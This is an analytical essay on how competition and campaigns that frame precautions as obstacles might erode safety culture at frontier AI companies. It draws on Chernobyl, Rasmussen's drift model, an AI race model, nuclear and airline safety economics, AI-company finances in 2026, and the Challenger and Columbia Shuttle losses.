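# How influence campaigns that call precautions obstacles to progress could weaken safety culture in AI companies

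## What safety culture is and how it might be weakened

Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals. The idea comes from nuclear power and has spread to railways, oil refining and other industries in which a mistake can kill many people. It also matters at the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies take precautions, such as testing a model before release, that sacrifice time, money or capability now to lower the chance of harm later. Few enforceable rules require these precautions, so much depends on what the companies' leaders and staff treat as important.

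Competition pushes AI companies to move fast. One hypothesis is that if organised groups also keep describing precautions as obstacles to progress, leaders and staff may come to give safety less weight, perhaps without anyone deciding to. The description may be accurate in some cases. Some precautions have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, and a company loses little by dropping them.

### The term and its definitions

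The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on that year's reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The panel first defined the term five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), as an assembly of attitudes and characteristics, in both organisations and individuals, that ensures safety issues at a nuclear plant get "the attention warranted by their significance" and are treated "as an overriding priority". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) refers to core values and behaviours that result from a shared commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals".

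Both definitions depend on what happens when safety conflicts with other goals. When there is no conflict, everybody supports safety, so an observer learns little about the organisation. The IAEA panel therefore wanted the operator of a plant to tell all its staff that safety comes first, "overriding if necessary the demands of production or project schedules". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists nine traits of a good safety culture, such as leaders who show commitment to safety in their decisions and staff who can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. It adds that the traits matter "particularly in goal conflict situations", and gives production, schedule and cost as examples of the competing goals. Pressure to deliver more, sooner or at lower cost, felt by the people who also have to keep the work safe, is usually called production pressure.

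Under the 1991 definition, safety issues should get the attention "warranted" by their significance, which means they can get too much as well as too little. The same panel wanted regulators not to stifle innovation by insisting on approaches from the past.

### Climate, compliance and the safety of the product

A company may follow every written rule and still have a weak safety culture if its staff do not report near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. According to *Safety culture*, a publication of Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), people may ignore a hazard they know about because that is the custom, or because raising it is unlikely to lead to action and may be unwelcome.

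An audit that checks only compliance will not detect a weak safety culture if staff follow the rules but treat protections lightly. At Chernobyl, operators switched off the reactor's emergency core cooling system for the test that preceded the accident. The rules did not prohibit this in principle, and the Chief Engineer had given special approval. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) takes the view that the disabled system had no effect on what followed. It still treats the episode as a sign of poor safety culture, because staff left the system off for much longer than necessary while the reactor ran at half power.

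A survey might not catch the problem. Surveys measure what is usually called safety climate, which is how staff perceive safety in their organisation at the time. Perception surveys are by far the most common way of studying safety culture, as the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins notes in *Studying organisational cultures and their effects on safety*, and this has blurred the distinction between culture and climate. *Taming Prometheus*, a literature review by the American sociologist Susan Silbey (2009), found that much of the research defines culture as something shared but measures it by collecting individual attitudes. Staff at the company that hears of no near misses could sincerely answer that safety matters to them and to their managers, but a question about whether reporting a problem ever changes anything might get a different answer.

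Technical safety is a property of the reactor, the aircraft or the AI model. A product may be sound even if the organisation's safety culture is weak, and a careful organisation can still have a dangerous design. At Chernobyl, the control rods, which operators lower into the core to stop the reaction, could at first speed it up. More alert operators would not have fixed that flaw. In his foreword to a later report from the IAEA (2002), Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, wrote that engineered safeguards and formal management systems are essential, and that winning the workforce's commitment is equally important.

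But culture does affect the product over time, through what people do with bad news. Staff at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983. Nobody corrected it or made sure that the operators of similar reactors knew and acted. A company whose staff keep near misses to themselves loses the same kind of information. A rule requiring staff to report near misses would help only somewhat, because someone still has to recognise that an odd event was a near miss and think it worth reporting.

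### Precautions at AI companies

Before it releases a model, an AI company tests whether the model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. It also asks people to probe the model for dangers that nobody listed beforehand, which the industry calls red-teaming. It sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it promises to have stronger protections in place. It isolates its test systems so that a model that behaves badly during a test cannot reach the outside world. It devotes staff and computing power to safety research when it could use them for its next product. It can also pause a release or a training run until the protections are good enough.

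All of these depend on the company's own judgement, but some more than others. Outsiders can repeat a test if the company gives them access, and critics can hold the company to a threshold it has published. But the company mostly decides internally how much computing power safety researchers get, how tightly to seal a test system, and whether an ambiguous result justifies a two-week delay, and outsiders may never learn that there was a decision to make.

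Companies set out part of their safety culture in frontier safety frameworks. In these published policies, a company describes the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) names Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as the most prominent. Thirteen other developers, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish their own. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

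Campos and colleagues see the lack of a stated risk tolerance, a level of risk that the company undertakes not to exceed, as the most serious gap in the frameworks. Their scheme links this tolerance to a measured indicator of the danger (such as a model's score on hacking tasks) and a measured indicator of how well the protections work. Once a company has fixed any two of these, the third follows. Few protections exist for the gravest risks, so in practice their strength is close to a given, and a company that means to stay within its tolerance has to limit what its models can do. A company that never wrote down a tolerance can let capability rise and accept more risk without leaving a record that it did so.

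In aviation, the regulator rather than the manufacturer sets the tolerance for risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues observed that AI developers set their own tolerance implicitly, by choosing which protections to adopt, and that most outsiders cannot infer it from those choices. In early 2025, when they were writing, they could still say that the industry lacked regulatory oversight. Legislators have since made some duties binding, but companies still make most of these choices.

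### The argument in five premises

The hypothesis that campaigns could weaken safety culture at these companies is easier to test in pieces.

1. Many precautions at AI companies rest on judgement. No outside rule settles how long to test, what counts as a worrying result or when to stop, so the priorities of leaders and staff do.

2. Competition makes precautions more costly to keep. A month of testing is cheap for a company without rivals. It is expensive when another company may release a similar model in the meantime.

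3. The loss of a precaution can go unnoticed until harm occurs. If a company halves its testing and nothing bad happens, the shorter test looks adequate, whether or not it is.

4. The way people describe a precaution changes how others judge it. A frame is a way of presenting a matter that makes some of its aspects prominent and so suggests how to judge it. The same two weeks of testing can be "two more weeks of delay" or "the two weeks in which we find out whether it helps people make weapons". The first is an example of the obstacle frame, which presents a precaution mainly as something that stands in the way of progress.

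5. Organised campaigns spread the obstacle frame, and it reaches the people who decide. An influence campaign is a planned and coordinated effort to change what a group believes or does, often with its source, funding or scale concealed. For the premise to hold, the message has to get as far as the executives, researchers and board members who choose between a launch date and a precaution.

The first three premises would be enough for safety culture to weaken without any campaign, which makes the last two hard to establish. If a company cuts its testing while a campaign is running, competition alone may explain the cut. Evidence for one of the last two premises also doesn't establish the other. An experiment in which wording shifts people's judgement doesn't show that a campaign has influenced a company's board, and a campaign can have a large budget without changing anyone's mind. A critic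 could also accept all five premises and still welcome the outcome, if the precautions that disappear were doing little good.

### Whether the concept is circular

An older objection is that "safety culture" may be too vague a concept for anyone to observe it weakening, or it may be circular, because investigators infer from an accident that the culture was bad and then use the bad culture to explain the accident. Either problem would undermine the argument before any evidence was considered.

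The Chernobyl investigation gives some reason to be suspicious of safety culture as an explanation, because the IAEA's panel kept that diagnosis even after its account of the accident changed. In 1986 the panel, relying on the Soviet account, put most of the blame on the operators and criticised their lack of safety culture. By 1992 it had learned that several of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule and that the reactor's design deserved much more of the blame. It still found safety culture deficient, but now among the designers, builders and regulators as well.

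Silbey objects that writers use culture as both the explanation of a disaster and the remedy for it, often without specifying how one leads to the other. Her example of loose usage is an American chemical industry spokesman's response to the chemical disaster at Bhopal, India, in December 1984. He pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries (two years before the nuclear experts used the phrase). Eight months later, a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident. Government inspectors had earlier found that plant in good working order, but now called it an accident waiting to happen. Silbey also thinks that talk of culture tends to shift responsibility onto workers with little authority and to hide conflicts of interest and power inside the organisation.

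Hopkins has a related complaint, though he does not reject the idea of culture and has proposed accident inquiries as a way to study it. The trade publication Safety Solutions quotes him as calling the phrase so "widely misused and misunderstood as to be an impediment". In *The Use and Abuse of “Culture”*, he advises that culture is usually better used to describe how a group behaves than to explain what an individual did. In a broadcast for Safe Work Australia, he said the deeper question is why the group behaves that way. A description leaves that question open, so on this view investigators who find that a group had a poor safety culture should go on to ask why.

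The reply to the charge of circularity is that an observer can assess safety culture before an accident. The IAEA panel expected every organisation to respond to its definition with "But this is what we do already", so it listed things to check: how many repair orders are pending, how long safety systems stay out of service, and whether staff follow procedures when a quicker method is available. At Chernobyl, an observer could have found the uncorrected fault in the control rods three years before the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission holds that performance can be monitored over time and may point to problems in the culture, although it leaves the monitoring of values to the organisations themselves. In 2010 a nuclear industry body compared its survey of safety culture with the traits on the regulator's draft list and found that the results supported them, which is some evidence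 that the traits describe something real. Researchers have also studied the separate question of whether the traits predict accidents.

A company can measure safety early and still measure the wrong thing. In March 2005, an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had relied heavily on individual injury rates, which count incidents such as slips and falls, and those rates had been improving. Silbey recounts from the independent panel's report that BP mistook this improvement for evidence that it was controlling the dangers in the plant's design and management. An AI company could make the same mistake by counting completed safety trainings. Better indicators would be how often a test result has delayed a release, how many near misses staff report, and how much of their promised computing power safety researchers received.

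The objection is partly right. The 1991 definition requires that safety issues get the attention they warrant, and somebody has to decide how much that is. Specialists disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is, so nobody can establish from an indicator that a company gives safety the right weight. But the hypothesis about campaigns requires only that a company gives safety less weight than it used to when faced with similar evidence of danger. Someone with access to the company's records could check this by comparing two release decisions made a year apart.

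## How competition makes precautions more costly

Competition could lead a company to test less than it did a year earlier, even though the evidence of danger is no weaker. This could happen gradually, through many small cuts that nobody saw as safety decisions. Or managers might consider both the risk and a rival's progress, and decide to accept the risk. Researchers have modelled both possibilities.

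### Drift towards a boundary that is hard to see

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish systems engineer at Risø National Laboratory, studied industrial accidents for several decades. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries, beyond which the company fails economically, the workload is more than staff will accept, or the work is no longer safe. Within these boundaries, people have a good deal of freedom in how they do a job, and they keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random jostling of molecules in a gas.

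But the variations tend in one direction. Managers ask for efficiency, which pushes work away from economic failure, and staff look for easier ways to do things, which pushes it away from overload. Both pressures move work towards the third boundary, and people know only roughly where it lies. Managers can see an overspent budget at the end of the month and employees can tell when they are tired, but a team that has used up most of its safety margin may get no signal at all. If crossing the boundary is irreversible, the team may not find out it was close until an accident happens.

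Backup protections make the boundary harder to see. When several defences guard against the same accident, losing one has no immediate effect, and one department's remaining safety margin depends on how much of theirs other departments have used. Rasmussen finds this pattern in the case of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different departments and firms had added equipment to the ship, accepted overloaded lorries and too many passengers, transferred the ship to another route and pressed the crew for time. Each was trying to save money or time in their own area, and none of them could see how these decisions combined. Something similar could happen at an AI company if one team shortened a test because another team monitors the model after release, while the monitoring team cut its coverage because the model had passed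 its tests.

In Rasmussen's diagram, campaigns for safety culture push against the pressures of cost and effort. He thinks they work only while they continue, because those pressures never stop. He does not discuss campaigns that push the same way as cost and effort, but in his model they would speed up the drift. He prefers to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. He suggests this may be both safer and more efficient than wide margins, which tend to wear away unpredictably under pressure. His model therefore gives some support to the view that a precaution can be larger than it needs to be.

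Rasmussen's model draws on court reports from disasters, among them Bhopal, Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. One weakness of this evidence is that it leaves out companies that were under the same pressure to save money but had no accident. Nearly every organisation is under that pressure, so an investigator who starts from an accident will nearly always find it. Chernobyl is also an odd example of what Rasmussen calls an "aggressive, competitive environment", because a Soviet state power station had no commercial rivals. Production pressure can evidently arise without competition, so a company with no rivals could still drift.

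### A race between two teams

In Rasmussen's model, people approach the boundary without knowing it, whereas *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that developers know exactly what risk they are taking. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

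A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e ("enmity") measures how much the team minds a rival winning. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the difference between them the lead. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing less than s − lead. The best it can get from undercutting is therefore a payoff just below s − lead. If it holds back, the leader wins, and the laggard's expected payoff is s × (1 − e), or s − es. Undercutting is worthwhile when s − lead is greater than s − es, which simplifies to s > lead/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it stops at that point, or at total safety if the ratio is above 1:

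leader's safety = min(1, lead/e)

With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

In the middle row, if the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.4 and expect a payoff of about 0.4. Holding back would give it 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it would undercut the leader. If the leader chooses 0.4, undercutting and holding back each give the laggard at most 0.2, so it gains nothing by cutting its precautions further.

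A smaller lead reduces safety, as greater enmity does. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues also give a formula for the risk of disaster averaged over all possible leads. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the risk with two teams is about 67% when enmity is 1 and about 42% when it is 0.5. With five teams and enmity at 1, the risk is 83%.

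The results also depend on how much speed a team gains by dropping precautions. If capability can vary from 0 to 4, so that differences in skill matter more than differences in caution, the chance of disaster for two teams with e = 1 falls from 67% to 23%. Similarly, even in a fierce race, a company loses very little time by keeping a test that runs overnight alongside other work, but a six-week pause sets it back considerably.

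Enmity, e, is a fixed number in the model, but in practice how much a team minds losing depends on what it believes its rival would do with a win, and persuasion can change that belief. Someone who convinces a laboratory's leaders that a rival company, or China, would use powerful AI recklessly has raised e. In a close race, the leading team then takes fewer precautions, even though nobody's technology has changed. This inference goes beyond the paper, because Armstrong and colleagues discuss only how to lower enmity, by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. When the lead is larger than e, the leading team takes full precautions, and a slightly more hostile view of the rival makes no difference.

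These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has only one race and one winner, and no customer, court or regulator can punish a careless team. Companies in other dangerous industries do face such punishment, and economists have measured what happened to their safety when competition or financial pressure changed.

### Nuclear plants and airlines

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, much of the US electricity industry moved from regulated prices to competitive wholesale markets. Utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers, who had to accept the market price. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested this by comparing the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at those that stayed under price regulation. This difference-in-differences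 design removes the effect of anything that influenced all reactors at the same time, such as a new national rule.

Hausman found that safety improved after the nuclear plants were sold. Her 2014 summary of the work lists reductions in unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. The estimates are imprecise because these events are rare. The reactors were also running more, which by itself could have led to more incidents. Earlier research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that generation at the sold plants rose by 10 percentage points.

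The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai found that the sales had a considerably smaller effect on emergency shutdowns after they corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a published comment (2019). The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither reports that it got worse. With so few events, though, a small change in either direction could go undetected.

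Among airlines, however, lower profits were followed by more accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each airline's operating profit margin with its accidents the next year. After adjusting for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan operations, and conditions that changed from year to year, she found that a margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with 7.4% fewer accidents. At early-1980s accident rates, that means a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

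That estimate is uncertain, with a standard error more than half its size. The link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which counts against the explanation that good managers are good at both profits and safety. The link was clearest among small airlines, and profit had no clear effect on accidents at large ones. In separate data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, each extra percentage point of margin at small airlines went with 4 to 8% fewer reports, while higher profits at large airlines went with more reports. Rose warns that incident data are harder to interpret, because a careful airline may report more of what goes wrong.

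Rose measured profitability rather than competition. Her results would suggest that competition made flying less safe only if it had cut profits, and her data show no increase in accident risk after the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reported an average of 6.3 fatal airline accidents a year before deregulation and 3.8 a year afterwards. Those figures make a large deterioration in safety unlikely, but they don't show that competition made flying safer, since accident rates had been falling for decades as aircraft and air traffic control improved.

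In a later study, Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined all large US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2015), he found that accidents were most frequent when airlines were just meeting their profit targets, and less frequent when they were well above or well below them. This complicates the idea that airlines become unsafe because they are short of money. Madsen suggested that decision-makers may unconsciously pay less attention to safety when a target is within reach. If he is right, the riskiest time may be a quarter in which a small saving would let managers meet their profit target.

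### Why competition had different effects

Hausman attributes her result to the cost of an outage. A working reactor produces electricity much more cheaply than the fossil-fuel plants it competes with, so its owner earns a large profit while it runs. A safety incident that shuts the plant costs the owner that profit as well as the repair. Utilities under price regulation could largely recover their costs from customers, so they may have had less reason to avoid shutdowns. On this account, owners in competitive markets improved maintenance because it was profitable.

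This mechanism depends on a regulator who can close an unsafe plant, and Hausman says her result might no longer hold if safety rules became less strict. It also depends on the owner expecting later profits, and she warns that the owner of a plant about to close might skip repairs. Some of the small airlines Rose studied may have been in a similar position, short of money and unsure of surviving long enough to benefit from better maintenance. Rose also suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration may have supervised the largest airlines more tightly, which would have left them less room to economise in a bad year.

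The other difference is how visible the harm is and who pays for it. An airline can hardly conceal a crash, and passengers, insurers and employees can all punish the airline for one. Rose notes, however, that an airline may still spend too little on safety if it knows more about its own safety than they do. The danger of a nuclear catastrophe is much less visible. Hausman could not measure it directly and had to assume that it rises and falls with smaller incidents. The law also limits what an owner must pay after a catastrophe, so she thinks owners have too little incentive to prevent one.

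AI companies face both kinds of risk. A model that deletes a customer's files is like a reactor outage, because the customer notices and may stop paying. If a model helps a stranger plan an attack, it can keep earning money for the company, and the victims are probably not customers. No regulator oversees AI models as closely as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees reactors. Competition is therefore more likely to preserve precautions against failures that hurt customers than against failures that hurt other people.

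### What is at stake for AI companies in late 2026

Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If a model would sell well for six months before a rival's next release overtakes it, delaying its launch by a month loses about a sixth of that time. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $2.6 billion every two weeks. Two more weeks of testing would normally cost only part of that, because customers would keep paying for older models in the meantime, but it could cost more if they moved to a competitor and stayed there.

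Switching to another AI model is getting easier. The best closed models lead open ones, which anyone can download and modify, by only about four months on average, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI cited by Hürriyet Daily News. In the race model, that is a small lead. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different AI models, open models processed more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. The price of a given level of performance has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024.

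Anthropic accepts the premise that precautions put a company at a greater disadvantage when rivals don't take them. Hürriyet Daily News reports that, in the prospectus for its planned flotation, Anthropic warns investors that its models may improve more slowly than those of rivals who accept fewer limits. Lawyers list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so this is weak evidence that the slowdown has happened. Some precautions also reduce revenue. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* includes the company's estimate that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Excluding all of them would have cost about $2 billion in nine months, though some were probably rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers, which Anthropic also has commercial reasons to exclude.

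Economic failure is the first of Rasmussen's boundaries, and judged by its operating results, Anthropic doesn't resemble Rose's struggling small airlines. Its net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 is misleading, because most of it came from a rise in the value of notes that holders can convert into shares. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) puts the company's operating loss for that period at $693 million, on revenue of about $16.3 billion. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter.

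But Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it earns. Mint puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, with about half due by 2030. The total is about 27 times its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Other counts are lower because they leave out some types of contract, but by any of them Anthropic has to keep growing quickly to pay its bills, even if it is profitable today.

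OpenAI publishes less about its finances, but its investors also expect growth. Reuters reported in October that the company was telling them that its annualised revenue (a year's sales projected from a shorter period) would rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of the year. Later that month, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion, at a lower valuation. Mills's *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years. She argues that developers can profit from that spending only by staying ahead of each other.

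### When competition could reward safety

Large customers are the most promising source of such a reward. Cyprus Mail reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026. Companies that large can ask for evidence before they sign, and they have good reason to do so when they give AI agents access to their own systems. On Vercel, Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending despite cheaper alternatives. Customers are clearly willing to pay extra, but they may be paying for capability rather than safety. A bank that insists on protection for its own data also has little reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help someone else build a weapon.

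Liability could give AI companies a strong reason to prevent some of the harms that customers ignore, because the companies would have to pay for the damage themselves. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that its agents could cause losses that insurance may not cover, and that courts may not uphold the limits on liability in its contracts. A company that investors value at more than $1 trillion has a great deal to lose. The incentive is weaker for the largest disasters, because no company can pay out more than it owns, and weaker still if victims cannot prove which model contributed to the harm.

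Reputation rewards caution only if outsiders can tell careful companies from careless ones. Mills reports that AI models are revealing less about how they arrive at their answers, and that some people distrust independent evaluators because of their ties to the industry. A company that tests thoroughly then accepts a delay and may get no credit for the testing, because a competitor that skipped the tests can look just as safe until something goes wrong.

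## How standards slip unnoticed: the two Space Shuttle losses

A company that skips a test can look safe to its own staff as well as to outsiders. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA, which launched the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a fault that engineers had known about for years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called the process "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a departure from a standard as normal because no disaster has followed. NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) applies her term to both accidents.

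Vaughan had expected to find that managers broke rules under pressure, but concluded that they had largely followed them. They waived requirements by giving reasons, as NASA's procedures allowed. Such waivers differ from deliberate rule-breaking, which people know they are doing and usually hide.

Cost-cutting also differs from normalization. A manager who cancels a test to save money has made a choice and may know how much it reduces safety. Tight budgets can encourage normalization by making people more willing to accept a reassuring explanation, but standards can slip even when nobody saves money.

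A justified revision is the hardest to tell apart from a slipping standard, because it too can leave a looser one. Engineers often set their first limits cautiously because they know little, and later tests may show that a limit was stricter than necessary. Whether loosening it is justified depends on the reason for the change. Engineers can find a part's limit by loading it until it breaks, and they learn much less from a part that comes back from a flight damaged but in one piece.

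### How NASA came to accept burned seals

Each Shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments to keep hot gas in, and the designers expected no hot gas to touch the rings. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (June 1986), gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring on the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981. Reviewers did not consider this damage before the next flight.

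After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with a simulated 0.095 inches of damage still sealed. NASA flew the next mission in April on the basis of this margin of about 5%, which meant accepting damage up to a certain depth when the designers had allowed none.

The calculation assumed that the first ring in a joint would seal. On a flight in April 1985, the first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed. Gas burned away 0.171 inches of it, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and damaged the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then imposed a launch constraint, a formal flag on a problem that staff had to resolve or explain before the next flight. He waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight.

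Mulloy attributed the April damage to a ring that was not sealing, which a leak check at low air pressure had failed to reveal, so NASA would use a higher pressure. But high-pressure checks blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, and hot gas came through them. As NASA raised the pressure for the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with nozzle-ring damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Witnesses from both organisations told the Rogers Commission they had known that the extra holes could contribute to the damage.

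NASA did have some new evidence for its confidence. Mulloy testified that later tests with hot gas had shown a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. The tests did not show how to keep the gas away from the rings or how the rings would behave in the cold.

Premise 3, that the loss of a precaution can go unnoticed until harm occurs, therefore needs a qualification, because specialists did notice. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president in writing that a failure in a joint between segments could kill people. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that the team working on the seals was constantly being delayed. But the managers who could have stopped the flights had a file that listed the problem as acceptable.

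### The eve of the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous flight, a year earlier, the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between booster segments had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had blown past two of the primary rings, leaving soot behind them. Cold rubber is slow to spring back into shape, and in flight a ring had a fraction of a second to seal. In bench tests by Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal around it. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

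That evening, in a conference call, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. Mulloy disputed their reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against the launch until they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. Thiokol's senior vice president then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launching.

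Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night, its staff instead tried to show that the motor would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". The burden of proof had moved from those who wanted to launch to those who wanted to wait. Lund said he realised this only several days later. Boisjoly described the same reversal.

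The reversal mattered because the evidence was too incomplete for either side to prove its case, so whichever side had to prove it was bound to lose. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and gas had also leaked past rings on a flight at 75°F. Two tests of a ring at 30°F suggested that it would seal, but neither used a real joint.

Better analysis would have helped the engineers. The managers compared only the flights on which heat had affected the rings, and those showed no clear pattern between 53°F and 75°F. Including the unaffected flights shows that heat affected the rings more often on colder flights. In the Rogers Commission's table of the last 15 flights before the accident, the rings in the joints between segments had signs of heat on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only two of the eleven warmer flights. NASA had used the higher leak-check pressure on these joints for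 all 15 flights, so the checks cannot explain the difference.

Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. A late rule change does deserve scrutiny, but none of the earlier flights had been as cold, so they provided little evidence about the safety of this one. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer.

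Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The launch director and the head of the Shuttle programme testified that nobody had told them about Thiokol's objections.

### Columbia and the foam

The Shuttle's external fuel tank had a coat of insulating foam, and the design rules required that the tank shed no debris that could endanger the crew or the vehicle. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged Columbia's heat-resistant tiles, and NASA had to replace more than 300. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images.

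As Shuttles kept landing safely, managers came to treat foam strikes as a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. They classed the strikes as "in-family", NASA's label for a problem that staff had seen before and believed they understood. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Findings* that even after the accident, NASA did not fully understand why foam came off.

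In October 2002 a piece of foam measuring about 240 cubic inches broke off the Shuttle's external tank and hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required staff to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers had used that classification for every earlier foam loss they knew of from the same part of the tank, but this time they declined. They asked for an explanation by 5 December, although the next Shuttle was due to launch on 10 November, and later moved the deadline to after Columbia's planned return. NASA flew two more missions, the second of them Columbia's, before it had an answer.

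The Shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA cut the workforce and outsourced some of the safety oversight. Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA from 1992 to 2001, promoted the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". The slogan and the cuts coincided, so the programme's history cannot show how much difference the slogan made by itself.

NASA also faced a deadline. According to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*, it had told Congress that it would launch Node 2, a part of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, and several employees complained to the investigators about the pressure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the goal of finishing Node 2 on time had encouraged managers to keep flying after the October strike. The deadline is another example of production pressure without commercial competition.

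Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and a piece of foam hit its left wing about 82 seconds later. Staff noticed the strike only when they reviewed launch photographs the next day, according to a NASA case study (2011). Engineers tried several times to get images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests and cancelled one that had reached the military. Managers wanted the engineers to show a definite need for the images, which they could hardly do without knowing how bad the damage was. As before Challenger's launch, the people who were worried had to prove there was danger.

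Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have saved them had NASA found the damage in time, so the missing images may have deprived the crew of their only chance of survival.

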